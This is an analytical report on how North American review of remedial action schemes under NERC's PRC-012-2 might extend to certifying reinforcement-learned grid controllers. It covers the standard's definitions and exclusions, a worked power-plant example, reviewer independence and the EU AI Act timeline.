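# Can the validation of remedial action schemes serve as a template for certifying learned grid controllers?

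## What are a remedial action scheme and a learned grid controller?

A remedial action scheme is an automatic control on an electricity grid. It detects conditions that engineers specified in advance and responds with a preset action, such as disconnecting a generator. A learned grid controller also acts automatically, but its rule for turning measurements into actions, usually a neural network, was fitted to a large number of simulated cases by machine learning rather than written by engineers. North America has a settled procedure for reviewing, testing and re-evaluating remedial action schemes. There appears to be no published equivalent for learned controllers, so this report asks how much of the existing procedure would apply to them.

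Grids need automatic controls because their parts fail without warning. Lightning or a faulty breaker can take out a transmission line in a fraction of a second. A contingency is the loss of an element, such as a line or a generator, that the grid has to withstand. When a line fails, the power it carried moves at once onto the remaining lines and may push one of them above its rating, the flow it can safely carry. That line soon disconnects too. *Design and implementation of an environment* (2021), which describes a simulator for training grid controllers, gives an example in which losing one overloaded line overloads three more, and losing those three blacks out the whole simulated grid. In the same example, a single switching action inside one substation, taken in time, leaves no line overloaded.

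A power company could guard against a dangerous contingency by building another line or by keeping flows low enough all year that the contingency would do no harm, but both are expensive. A scheme lets the company run the existing lines harder and cut generation or demand only in the rare minutes after something fails. Schemes have spread mainly because they are usually cheaper and quicker to permit and build than major lines and power plants, according to the *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from WECC, the body that coordinates reliability in the western North American grid.

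### From arming to action

Under the official definition, which WECC reproduces, a remedial action scheme detects "predetermined System conditions" and automatically takes corrective action. It may adjust generation, immediately disconnect ("trip") generation or customers' demand ("load"), or reconfigure the network. Older documents call these schemes special protection systems. Ordinary protection finds a short circuit on a line and isolates that line, while a remedial action scheme handles the problems that the isolation causes elsewhere.

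The sequence begins with arming. The same line outage can be harmless when the grid is lightly loaded and cause overloads or unstable generators when it is heavily loaded, so most schemes stay passive until some measured quantity, often the flow on particular lines, passes a set level. A computer may arm the scheme, or a dispatcher may do it by hand from written instructions. An armed scheme does nothing yet. It waits for its trigger, typically the opening of a line. (Some schemes have no separate arming step and are always ready.)

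Detecting the trigger takes considerable engineering. Contacts on the circuit breaker show whether it is open, and a current close to zero suggests that the line is open at one end or the other. Where speed matters, the scheme can respond to the relay's command to open the breaker instead of waiting for the breaker to move. According to WECC, this saves one to five cycles of the alternating current, or 17 to 80 milliseconds.

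Short-term stability problems, in which generators fall out of step with one another or voltage collapses quickly, leave from a few cycles up to about a second to respond. A slow voltage collapse may allow several seconds, and an overheating line up to several minutes. No human operator can react to the fastest of these in time, so the response has to be decided beforehand.

The scheme's logic links each combination of arming level and trigger to an action. In planning studies, engineers simulate each contingency at different loadings to find the smallest action that keeps the grid within its limits. They also look for an upper bound, since too much action can be harmful. Shedding too much load, for example, can push voltages too high. The logic may run on a few wired relays or on a programmable industrial controller. Engineers document it in prose, equations, flow charts or tables, and tables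 are often the most useful.

*Optimal Design and Cascading Failure Evaluation of Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) shows how completely such logic can be written down. It models schemes that trip generators when a contingency overloads a line. Most of its variables are yes-or-no: whether a given contingency overloads a given line, whether a given scheme has triggered, and whether each generator is still running. An optimisation program then picks the smallest action that keeps the grid secure against a specified set of contingencies. The model gives no guarantee for contingencies outside that set, and real schemes likewise give none beyond the contingencies they were designed for.

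### A plant behind two lines

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets out the rules for remedial action schemes in its reliability standard PRC-012-2. The standard's supporting text, *Remedial Action Schemes*, contains two small illustrations. In one, a power plant feeds a city or other load centre through two lines, neither of which can carry the plant's full output alone, so a scheme cuts generation when either line goes out of service. In the other, a scheme arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts (MW). The two can be combined, with round numbers, into one simple example.

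The plant has eight units of 100 MW each. Two lines, A and B, connect it to the rest of the grid, and each is rated at 500 MW. With both lines in service, the plant can send out all 800 MW. If one line fails, the other carries the whole flow. The scheme therefore arms only when the flow exceeds 500 MW, since the remaining line would then be overloaded. If a line fails while the scheme is armed, the scheme trips one, two or three units, depending on the flow just before the failure. For simplicity, assume that the plant runs as many units as it can at full output, that one more unit supplies the remainder, and that the scheme trips only fully loaded units.

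| Case | Combined flow before the event | Line A | Line B | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 500 MW (unarmed) | In | In | None |
| 2 | Up to 500 MW (unarmed) | Out | In | None |
| 3 | Up to 500 MW (unarmed) | In | Out | None |
| 4 | Up to 500 MW (unarmed) | Out | Out | None |
| 5 | Above 500, up to 600 MW | In | In | None |
| 6 | Above 500, up to 600 MW | Out | In | Trip one unit |
| 7 | Above 500, up to 600 MW | In | Out | Trip one unit |
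| 8 | Above 500, up to 600 MW | Out | Out | None |
| 9 | Above 600, up to 700 MW | In | In | None |
| 10 | Above 600, up to 700 MW | Out | In | Trip two units |
| 11 | Above 600, up to 700 MW | In | Out | Trip two units |
| 12 | Above 600, up to 700 MW | Out | Out | None |
| 13 | Above 700, up to 800 MW | In | In | None |
| 14 | Above 700, up to 800 MW | Out | In | Trip three units |
| 15 | Above 700, up to 800 MW | In | Out | Trip three units |
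| 16 | Above 700, up to 800 MW | Out | Out | None |

In each case where the scheme acts, the surviving line ends up carrying between 400 and 500 MW. When both lines are out, there is no line left to protect, and the plant's own protection shuts the units down.

These sixteen rows are the entire logic. Although flow is continuous, the scheme uses only which of four bands it falls in and whether each of the two lines is in or out, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 cases. A reviewer who has never visited the plant can object to a specific row, such as row 8. A technician can apply each row's inputs to the controller in turn and compare the output with the last column. The table shows what the scheme will do with the inputs it gets, but not whether 500 MW is the right rating or whether the breaker contacts correctly indicate that a line is in or out.

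Dependability is the certainty that a scheme operates when it should. If the plant is sending out 750 MW, line A fails and the scheme does nothing, line B must carry 750 MW, though it is rated for only 500 MW. Security is the certainty that the scheme does not operate when it should not; the term does not refer to cybersecurity here. Operating without the conditions that should trigger the scheme is called an inadvertent operation. For example, if the scheme trips three units at 750 MW while both lines are healthy, the grid needlessly loses 300 MW of generation.

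Dependability and security need different remedies, and a remedy for one can weaken the other. For dependability, NERC mentions duplicate components, backup actions and deliberately tripping more than necessary, so that the action is still sufficient if one breaker fails to open. For security, it mentions voting, in which several devices must agree before anything trips. Duplicate controllers that can each trip units alone make a missed operation less likely but a false one more likely. Some large schemes therefore combine duplication with voting. WECC describes a design in which two of three controllers must agree, alongside a second set of three that votes separately.

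### How a controller learns

A learned controller's counterpart to a scheme's logic is its policy, which maps the state of the grid to an action. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers commonly set the weights by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Researchers used simulations to train and test all the learned controllers described below.

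Justin and Paternain (2024), in *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, provide a clear case. When generation suddenly falls short of demand, the frequency of the grid drops below its normal 60 hertz (Hz), and if it drops too far generators disconnect to save themselves. The conventional defence cuts off fixed blocks of customers at fixed frequency thresholds. Because the blocks take no account of the size of the disturbance, this sheds too much load or too little. Justin and Paternain replace the fixed blocks with a policy, and to train one they have to specify four things:

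- The state is what the policy receives as input: the real and reactive power at each generator and each load. (Reactive power is the part of the flow that sustains voltage and does no net work.)
- The action is a list of zeros and ones, one for each point where load can go. A one sheds 5% of the load there.
- The reward is minus the total load shed, so less shedding scores higher.
- A safety signal is 1 if the frequency stays between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz in a set of simulated disturbances, and 0 if it does not.

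Training then runs as a loop. The network receives a state and outputs an action. A simulator works out what the grid does next, and the training program returns the reward. An algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that actions which led to good results become more likely, and the loop starts again. The goal is the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

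where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over the courses that events may take, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The safety signal is used as a constraint, so its expected total must stay above a chosen level. A level of 1 would require every simulated course of events to end safely. Justin and Paternain considered that possibly too ambitious and set the level lower. This is a reasonable choice in training, but a training objective of this form differs from the table above, where each row is right or wrong. The objective concerns averages, so a policy can score well on it and still fail in a particular case that nobody has identified.

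Training also depends on the simulator, which may be an approximation. Solving the grid equations at each step took too long, so Justin and Paternain replaced the full calculation with a second model trained to classify states as safe or unsafe. This cut training time by over 90%, but any systematic error in the classifier could carry over to the policy.

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an older example of this loop, in which an agent (the usual word for a policy together with its learning procedure) learns to keep voltages within limits. It trained over 10,000 simulated episodes, each with one of four lines out, chosen at random. At first, when the outages were new to it, the agent needed more actions to repair the voltages, but after several hundred trials it needed fewer than two in most episodes. A further version of the experiment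 gave a higher reward when a single action was enough.

That adjustment is typical of how engineers steer a learned controller. They change its reward in the hope of changing its behaviour. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) trains a policy to disconnect lines to stop a cascade of failures. To discourage pointless switching, it penalises the policy for disconnecting a line that is already out and for any disconnection that has the same effect as doing nothing. Training also starts from a policy pre-trained to do nothing. The effect of a reward is not always easy to predict. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared six reward functions for the same task. The simplest, which registers only whether the grid survived, produced better controllers than elaborate ones that combined several aims.

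### The main kinds of learned controller

The controller that Zetto and colleagues trained belongs to the largest family in this literature, topology-switching controllers, which open and close breakers to send power along different routes. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) explain in *Power Grid Topology Control* that this approach is appealing because the breakers are already there and can withstand tens of thousands of operations, whereas changing generator output or customer demand usually costs money. Switching a breaker can also alter flows across the whole network, which is useful but makes the consequences of a bad switch hard to confine.

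In the usual simulator, each substation has two internal connection bars, and every line, generator or load that meets there can attach to either. Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025) note in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that a substation with N such elements therefore has up to 2^N configurations, or 1,024 for ten elements. They trained their controller on a test grid of 14 substations and 20 lines, in five-minute steps, over episodes of at most 8,064 steps (four weeks). An episode ends early if the grid blacks out, and success is measured by how long the episode lasts. The controller has 21 agents, one for each line plus a manager that selects which of them acts. All of them first learned to imitate an expert program, then learned by trial and reward.

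Zetto and colleagues used a grid of the same size, but their controller searches through simulated sequences of future actions before it picks one. Training took about 40 million steps. The controller searches only when the load on a line passes a threshold, set at 98% of the line's limit in their baseline, and otherwise leaves the grid unchanged. So even here, a human-written rule determines when the learned part runs, somewhat like arming.

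Controllers for emergency load shedding form a second family, and not all of them use reinforcement learning. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Machine Learning for Scalable and Optimal Load Shedding Under Power System Contingency*, start from an optimisation that calculates the best load to shed after a contingency. In a large grid, this calculation needs too much computing and communication to finish before the failure spreads. So they train a neural network offline for each load centre, and after a contingency each network computes its share of the solution from local measurements alone. Justin and Paternain's frequency controller also belongs to this family.

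A third family of learned controllers manages voltage and frequency in normal operation, making frequent adjustments and seldom disconnecting anything. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage and frequency control among the tasks researchers have used reinforcement learning for, along with managing demand and energy storage.

The learned controller most like a remedial action scheme is perhaps the policy in *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (2024). When the simulated grid becomes critical, the policy chooses between removing a line and adjusting generators. During training it sometimes explores untried actions, and physical flow equations narrow the candidates to those likely to relieve the most heavily loaded line. The paper calls the result a remedial control policy, and it can take some of the same actions as a conventional scheme, but no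 engineer specified which action follows which event.

### The same plant with a learned controller

Suppose the owner of the eight-unit plant replaces the scheme with a learned controller. A neural network reads 200 measurements of flows, voltages, breaker positions and unit outputs from the plant and the wider grid. It can trip any subset of the eight units. The owner has trained it on simulated line failures at many levels of output and demand, with a heavy penalty whenever the surviving line exceeds its rating and a light penalty for each megawatt tripped.

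A sensible motive for the change is to avoid tripping more generation than necessary. Suppose the flow is 640 MW, from six units at 100 MW and one at 40 MW. If line A fails, the scheme trips two full units and removes 200 MW, although 140 MW would be enough. A network that had learned to trip one full unit and the 40 MW unit would bring the flow on line B to exactly 500 MW and keep 60 MW more on the grid. It might also learn to respond to more distant conditions that the table ignores.

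With the network, the owner gives up the scheme's table of actions. The scheme could trip zero, one, two or three units, so it had four possible outputs. The network has 2⁸, or 256. Even if each of the 200 measurements could take only two values, there would be 2²⁰⁰ input combinations, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and the measurements actually vary continuously. Most of those combinations can never occur, because physics ties flows and voltages together, but nobody has a list of the ones that can. If the network trips units 2, 5 and 7, there is no row to compare the action with, and no stated arming level to show whether it should have been ready to act.

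This matters because the existing procedure was developed for controls that somebody had specified. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the standard, PRC-012-2, in September 2017. Its purpose is to ensure that remedial action schemes do not themselves introduce unintentional or unacceptable risks to the grid (FERC, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard*, 2017). It has been in force since 1 January 2021, and Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026), a presentation from the Texas regional reliability body, still lists its compliance dates. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists artificial intelligence tools among the main subjects of the next three years but includes no project to revise PRC-012-2. Under the standard, a scheme's owner submits a description of it for review by the reliability coordinator, the body with the widest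 view of grid operation in the area. The owner must resolve any problems before the scheme enters service. The planning coordinator, which studies the area's future grid, re-evaluates the scheme periodically. The owner analyses each operation and each failure to operate, corrects deficiencies and carries out functional tests, while the reliability coordinator keeps a database of all schemes in its area.

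An owner could complete all of these steps for the learned controller, including submitting a description, undergoing a review and filing a test report. It is much less clear whether the steps would still produce evidence that the controller is safe to connect without the sixteen-row table, and the answer probably differs from step to step.

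## Would a learned controller already fall under the rules for remedial action schemes?

The owner of the eight-unit plant has to follow PRC-012-2 only if the learned controller counts as a remedial action scheme. That depends on the definition and its fourteen exclusions, which NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014) sets out with the drafting team's reasons. The definition describes a scheme as "designed to detect predetermined System conditions" and to take corrective action automatically.

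The definition's lists of corrective actions and objectives are not exhaustive. The listed objectives include keeping flows and voltages acceptable and limiting cascading failures. A neural network that trips generators to keep line B within its rating clearly takes corrective action automatically, but it is unclear whether it fits the word "predetermined" in the definition.

### What "predetermined" could mean

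"Predetermined" could mean that somebody wrote the conditions down before the scheme entered service. The sixteen-row table meets that standard, but the network does not. One of the NERC drafting team's examples supports this strict reading. It concerns subsynchronous resonance, an oscillation below the grid's normal frequency that can damage a generator's shaft. The team excluded protection that measures the oscillation directly, but counted as schemes those controls that watch for particular grid configurations and loadings that engineers had already identified in studies as risky for the generator.

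"Predetermined" could also mean only that the conditions are fixed before the event. If π(x) is the action that the policy selects when the measurements are x, the conditions in which it acts form the set

A = {x : π(x) ≠ do nothing}.

Once the owner freezes the weights after training, A stops changing, although nobody can print it as a table. On this looser reading, a frozen policy qualifies as a scheme but one that keeps learning in service does not, even though it probably needs review more.

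A learned controller that responds to an unusual state of the grid would have fitted easily under the older definition, which covered "abnormal or predetermined" conditions. The team narrowed that definition because it was so broad that it could include voltage regulators and capacitor controls, which would then have had to meet the requirements on single-component failures. The team gave no separate reason for dropping "abnormal", so the difficulty for learned controllers looks like a side effect of excluding those devices.

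A learned controller can meet the definition even on the strict reading, because "predetermined" describes the conditions and not the actions. The response need not be preset, although in conventional schemes it is. If the plant's owner keeps the 500 MW arming level and the line-opening trigger, and lets the neural network choose only which units to trip, the controller still detects written-down conditions and takes corrective action, so it is a remedial action scheme. The loading threshold in Zetto and colleagues' topology controller is also a written-down condition. Perversely, an owner who removes the threshold, so that the policy can act at any time, has a better argument for avoiding review.

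The plant's learned controller is better treated as a scheme, with or without the threshold. Its owner trained it on line failures so that it would respond to them, so it is fair to say that it is "designed to detect" them. It would be strange for a reviewer to exempt it because nobody knows exactly when it will act.

Running the policy as software in a control room would not change this. Grid companies monitor and operate their networks through an energy management system, and NERC's team concluded that automatic actions by such a system could be a scheme if the system detects predetermined conditions and takes the corrective actions in the definition. Only those functions, not the whole system, would then belong to the scheme. The team added that identifying a scheme does not depend on the hardware or platform. In 2014 it was presumably thinking of relays and ordinary programs, but the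 principle makes it hard to argue that a neural network is exempt because of how it computes.

### The exclusions that matter

The team wanted a definition broad enough to cover the variety of schemes, and it added the exclusions to keep out ordinary protection and control equipment. Four of the exclusions are relevant to learned controllers.

Controllers of reactive-power equipment, such as capacitors and adjustable transformers, do not count as remedial action schemes if they are at the same station as the equipment and measure only quantities there. A learned controller could meet both conditions, but it would lose this exclusion if it used measurements from another station. Using such measurements is often the reason for wanting a learned controller.

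Controls that switch capacitors and reactors remotely are also exempt if they regulate voltage and replace switching that someone would otherwise do by hand. NERC's team gave a substantive reason for this exemption, which is that such controls "are for general application to all System conditions", for example to reduce losses, and do not respond to predetermined conditions. This suggests that the team saw "predetermined" as the opposite of "all the time", which matters for any policy that runs continuously.

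It is unclear how far this exclusion extends. Kansal, of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a planned tool that would schedule reactive power and voltage settings 8 to 24 hours ahead, coordinating switched capacitors and reactors, transformers, power-electronic compensators and generators. The tool uses optimisation, not learning, but a learned version that operated this equipment directly would control much more than the capacitors and reactors named in the exclusion.

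An automatic sequence is exempt if only a system operator can start it. The team reasoned that the operator still makes the decision and can carry out the steps by hand if the sequence fails. Arming a scheme by hand does not make it exempt, because the operator has not decided that the scheme should act.

Finally, the definition excludes generator controls, including the governors that regulate a turbine's speed and the regulators that hold a generator's voltage steady. It also excludes automatic generation control, in which a central computer adjusts the output of many generators every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. For these, as for the local reactive-power controllers, the team's only stated reason was consistency with industry practice. That is a fair reason to exempt equipment whose behaviour engineers have known for decades, but a poor one to exempt a newly trained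 policy that does the same job.

A function can also lose its exemption when it is combined with others, because the exclusions cover only items that do not "individually" constitute a scheme. Automatic reclosing, which puts a line back into service after a fault, is exempt on its own. If the same scheme also cuts generation to prevent an overload, the reclosing becomes part of a remedial action scheme. A single policy that took over several exempt functions and added a corrective one would presumably count as a remedial action scheme too.

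### Four learned controllers

The answer is clearest for load shedding in response to low voltage. The definition excludes automatic underfrequency and undervoltage load shedding "comprised of only distributed relays", meaning separate devices spread over the grid. Other NERC standards cover that kind of load shedding. But NERC's team stated that centrally controlled load shedding based on low voltage is a remedial action scheme. Using a neural network as the central controller would not change that, unless the argument about "predetermined" holds.

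The low-frequency case is harder to decide. Justin and Paternain's policy does the work of underfrequency load shedding, which the older definition excluded without qualification, and the team's remark about central control mentions only voltage. Both points favour an exemption. But a single policy that reads the power at every generator and load, and does not even take frequency as an input, is hardly a set of distributed relays. A reviewer could defend either decision, because the current text favours treating the policy as a scheme while the drafting history favours leaving it out. An exempt version would probably still come under PRC-006, NERC's standard for underfrequency load shedding.

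Zhou and Zhu's networks are local, with one for each load centre. Being local probably does not exempt them from the rules, because they shed load in response to a contingency and not simply to low voltage or frequency.

There is a strong case that learned topology switching counts as a remedial action scheme, because the definition includes "Reconfiguring a System" and none of the exclusions fits. One exclusion covers equipment that disconnects an overloaded line to save that line from damage, but a topology controller relieves the line by switching something else. The team also counted cross-tripping within a single substation as a scheme, because reconfiguring the network can be critical to reliability and "merits the review and oversight". The argument against is that a policy that considers switching every five minutes, whatever the state of the grid, looks like the "general application"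 that the team contrasted with remedial action. But the team made that remark to explain an exclusion for capacitors and reactors, and applying it to transmission lines would be a stretch. Topology controllers should therefore count as schemes, and a written loading threshold makes this easier to argue.

Learned frequency regulation almost certainly falls outside the definition of a remedial action scheme. The definition excludes automatic generation control by name, and this covers a policy that replaces it and sends the same kind of signals to the same generators. The exclusion also extends to generator controls "such as, but not limited to" the ones listed. The team did call these controls "traditional", which a neural network is not, but that word appears in the explanation and not in the definition. The answer changes only if the policy can also take remedial action, such as tripping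 load after a large plant fails. That function would be a scheme, by the same reasoning that the team applied to energy management systems.

An adviser is a learned system that proposes actions for an operator to carry out. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes using machine learning recommendations in this way to help operators decide faster at critical moments. An adviser takes no action automatically, so it falls outside the definition of a remedial action scheme even without the exclusions. If the operator's approval starts an automatic sequence, the exclusion for operator-started sequences also applies.

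The argument for treating an adviser as a scheme is that, in practice, an operator with a minute to act and forty proposed switching steps on the screen may approve them without being able to check them. The drafting team's reasoning covers a sequence that fails to execute, because the operator can then perform the steps manually, but it doesn't cover a wrong sequence that executes perfectly. Human review also works better against some errors than others. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the Texas regional reliability body, includes a small teaching example in which a model labels points on a local network as normal or at risk of voltage trouble. The model raised two false alarms, which an operator could look into and dismiss. It also missed five of the 21 points that were at risk, which would have left an operator with nothing to review.

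Even so, the present rules don't cover the adviser. They would if its owner let the operator switch on automatic execution for the next hour, since that counts as arming.

### Exempt because of what it replaces

These results do not correspond very well to risk. Suppose one learned controller replaces the scheme at the eight-unit plant, and another replaces automatic generation control for a whole region and can move each of 20 plants up or down by 100 MW. The plant's controller can remove at most 800 MW, while the regional one can misallocate 2,000 MW, yet only the plant's controller needs the reliability coordinator's review before it enters service.

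The regional controller is not necessarily more dangerous, despite the larger number, because generators usually take minutes to follow its signals. Operators may therefore have time to notice a fault and suspend the control, whereas a tripped unit is lost at once. Separate standards also cover how well each area balances supply and demand, though they mostly apply to results. None of this affects which controller gets a review, and the regional controller avoids one because the equipment it replaces was on a list of exemptions.

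NERC's team considered using studies to screen for schemes instead of a list, but rejected the idea as laborious and too dependent on assumptions that would differ between companies. It also kept consequence classes out of the definition. A list is quicker and more consistent, and it works well as long as the type of equipment is a good guide to its behaviour. That is no longer true of learned controllers, because two policies with the same inputs and the same job can behave quite differently depending on their training.

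Owners are also the first to decide which of their controls are schemes. The team expected them to do this for existing controls during the year before the definition took effect. In a doubtful case, then, the company that would have to pay for the review makes the first judgement.

A modest fix would be to stop applying the exclusions for generator controls and remote voltage regulation to any learned controller that can act on more than one station. The rules for conventional equipment would not change, which would avoid the team's earlier concern about covering every voltage regulator. The 2014 plan offers a precedent for the transition, as it gave owners of newly identified schemes at least 36 months from regulatory approval to comply fully.

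### NERC's plans for artificial intelligence

No such repair is in progress. NERC published a white paper on artificial intelligence in real-time operations in November 2024, but white papers aren't binding, and nothing binding appears to have followed. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy, responded to a request that focused more on how AI could improve the grid's reliability, security, operations and planning than on how it should be approved.

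In the Texas presentation, Dziho reports that the regional body rates AI as a moderate risk, and describes it as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators. The recommended safeguards include human review of AI recommendations and fitting AI into NERC's existing framework. These are sensible for AI that advises operators, but the existing framework for a controller that acts by itself is the definition above, which has gaps.

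The draft standards plan of August 2026 gives priority to AI tools, computational loads (data centres and similar facilities), cloud technologies and a reform of NERC's procedures. NERC expects to finish nine projects before the new procedures take over, and estimates that drafting will take 20,630 hours. Cloud services and computational loads account for 12,792 of those hours (62%). None of the nine projects is about AI tools, and neither are any of the thirteen that NERC intends to hold over.

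The work on computational loads has moved quickly. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted a proposal on them to federal regulators in November 2026. So NERC's rule-making already addresses AI as a consumer of electricity, but not yet as a controller of the grid.

Any stakeholder may still propose a project on learned controllers. It would probably go through the new procedure, which NERC expects to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. Proposals now tend to need at least three industry ballots, while earlier projects averaged two. A binding rule before 2028 therefore seems unlikely. The plan may also change. The comment period on the draft ended on 3 September 2026, according to Texas RE.

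### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Annex III of the Act classifies some systems as high-risk based on their use, including those used as safety components in the supply of electricity.

The Act classifies the four controllers differently. Learned load shedding that prevents a collapse is a likely candidate for the high-risk class, whether it runs centrally or in distributed relays. Learned frequency regulation could also qualify, since the Act does not exempt replacements for automatic generation control. Topology switching might qualify when it protects the grid from cascading failures but not when it only lowers costs, although one policy may do both. An adviser can still fall under the Act when a person carries out its proposals, because the Act's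 definition of an AI system includes software that produces recommendations. The hard question in Europe is what counts as a safety component, and the answer does not depend on the word "predetermined".

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected and mandatory risk management among the postponed duties. It says the delay allows time to prepare technical standards, guidelines and national authorities. Until December 2027, a European grid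 company can put a learned load-shedding controller into service without meeting the high-risk requirements, though it must still follow the ordinary rules for operating a grid.

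## Who could review a learned controller independently, and what would they need to see?

If the owner of the eight-unit plant accepts that its learned controller is a remedial action scheme, the controller must pass the review in Requirements R1 to R3 of PRC-012-2 before it may trip anything. Under R1, the owner sends the reliability coordinator the information listed in Attachment 1. Under R2, the coordinator has four full calendar months to review the scheme against the checklist in Attachment 2 and reply in writing, unless both sides agree on another schedule. Before the scheme can enter service, the owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator identifies, as R3 requires. Functional modifications and retirements go through the same steps.

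NERC set no deadline for the owner's answers because an owner who wants to use the scheme already has a reason to answer quickly. The owner or the coordinator may propose a fix for a problem, but the coordinator makes the final decision. The coordinator may also ask about anything that affects reliability, even if it is not on the checklist.

Review of a remedial action scheme can be fairly light in practice, which is realistic when the scheme's logic fits on a page. In *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, written before FERC had approved the standard, utility engineers Henneberg and Erwin suggest that a coordinator might hold review meetings three times a year or arrange conference calls to fit a project's schedule. One meeting might cover schemes from several owners.

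### Why the reliability coordinator does the review

NERC gave two reasons for choosing the reliability coordinator to review remedial action schemes. First, the coordinator is more independent. Owners, planning coordinators and transmission planners may have business relationships with one another, while the reliability coordinator is less likely to have a stake in a particular scheme. Second, it has the widest view of the grid, so it is best placed to notice when two schemes interfere with each other. An earlier version of the standard made regional bodies responsible for reviews. Henneberg and Erwin recount that FERC objected, partly because those bodies also audit and enforce NERC's standards.

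An owner who saves money by loading lines more heavily wants approval just as much whether engineers wrote the scheme's logic or a training program fitted it. If anything, independence matters more for a learned controller. An outsider can find a mistake in the sixteen-row table without the owner's help, but for the network, the owner or its vendor chose the simulated cases, built the simulator, set the reward and ran the tests. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from people who want the controller approved. The requirement for an independent reviewer can stay as it is, but the reviewer should also have its own test cases.

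Some reliability coordinators, including ERCOT, also operate the grid, and a learned topology controller could well be their own software. The standard defines a scheme's owner as a transmission owner, generator owner or distribution provider that owns all or part of the scheme, so it doesn't include coordinators. The companies whose breakers the software opens might count as part-owners instead. They would then have to submit a dossier on a policy they had never seen to the organisation that trained it. A neighbouring coordinator would be a better reviewer in that case.

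### How one controller can disarm another

The wide-area view matters because controllers can interfere with each other even when each works correctly. Suppose two lines, north and south, carry power from a generating region to a city. Each is rated at 800 MW, and they normally share the flow equally. An existing scheme protects them by measuring only the north line and arming when that line carries more than 400 MW, because the total then exceeds what one line could carry alone. If either line opens while the scheme is armed, the scheme trips 200 MW of generation.

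One afternoon the total is 900 MW, with 450 MW on each line, and the scheme is armed. Another company owns a learned topology controller nearby. A smaller line close to the city is approaching its limit, so the controller rearranges the connections inside a substation. This relieves the smaller line but also moves 100 MW from the north line to the south line, so they now carry 350 MW and 550 MW. Every line is within its rating, and the controller has succeeded by the measure used in its training. But the scheme has disarmed, so if either line now fails, nothing trips and the other line must carry 900 MW, which is 100 MW too much.

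Switching in the other direction can cause an inadvertent operation. When the total flow is 700 MW, either line could carry all of it alone. If the controller shifts flow until the north line carries 420 MW, the scheme arms, and the next line failure trips 200 MW unnecessarily.

Neither company could easily find this problem by itself. The scheme's engineers assumed an equal split, which was a fair assumption until somebody installed a topology controller. The coordinator keeps a database of all the schemes in its area, so it at least knows that both controllers exist. The repair is simple, too: the scheme can arm on the sum of the two flows. (That would count as a functional modification, since the scheme would monitor a new quantity, so it would need a review as well.)

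The hard part is finding harmful interactions with other schemes. For a conventional scheme that switches substations, the coordinator can read which switching actions are possible and when, and simulate each one alongside the other schemes. For a learned controller, the coordinator would have to run the policy in its own model of the grid, with the other schemes included, over many grid conditions. It would then look for every case in which a switching action moves another scheme's arming quantity across its arming level. Henneberg and Erwin counted 552 schemes in North America, of which 282 were in the western grid in April 2016. A controller that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. A panel in a meeting can't do a search of this size by hand, so the coordinator needs a working copy of the policy, or some way to query one, to run the search by computer.

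NERC gives a subtler example of an adverse interaction. A scheme that reconfigures the network also changes how much current would flow into a short circuit, which can upset the coordination of protective relays. A simulator that calculates only ordinary line flows would not reveal this problem. Interactions between two learned controllers could be worse. If each company trained its policy in a simulator that left out the other's, both policies will operate under conditions that were absent from their training, and they may undo each other's switching.

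### The dossier, item by item

Attachment 1 has seventeen items, plus three for retirements. Six of the seventeen carry over to a learned controller almost unchanged: maps and drawings, any corrective action plan behind the change, future plans for the grid, other coordinators affected, the equipment used, and devices that do several jobs. For these devices, NERC already asks how the owner handles firmware upgrades, and the same question could cover new versions of the controller's policy.

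Four items concern the limited-impact designation, inadvertent operation, component failure and functional testing. Their headings can stay, but the analysis behind them has to change. The remaining seven depend more directly on knowing what the controller will do. The table compares the answers the plant's owner could give for the scheme and for the network.

| Item in Attachment 1 | Answer for the scheme | Answer for the network |
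|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Trips units after a line failure so that the other line stays within its rating | The same purpose, without a full account of how the network achieves it |
| Database entry | Trips at most 300 MW | Can trip up to 800 MW |
| Contingencies and conditions | Loss of line A or B with a flow above 500 MW | The grid conditions for which the owner wants approval, and the contingencies simulated in training |
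| Actions | Trip one, two or three units | Any of 256 combinations, or fewer if a fixed limit outside the network blocks some |
| Technical studies | The simulations that gave the action for each band of flow | Tests of the finished network on cases kept out of training |
| Adverse interactions | A study of each action alongside other schemes | Joint simulation of the network and the other schemes |
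| Detection logic and settings | The sixteen rows | No direct equivalent |

In the last item, NERC asks for the "settings/parameters that control the operation" of the scheme. The owner could meet this literally on the first day by handing over the network's weights. A reviewer could use the weights to run the network, but could not tell from reading them which units it would trip at 750 MW. If the network passes the plant's 200 measurements through two layers of 256 nodes each to eight outputs, one for each generating unit, it has 119,304 weights.

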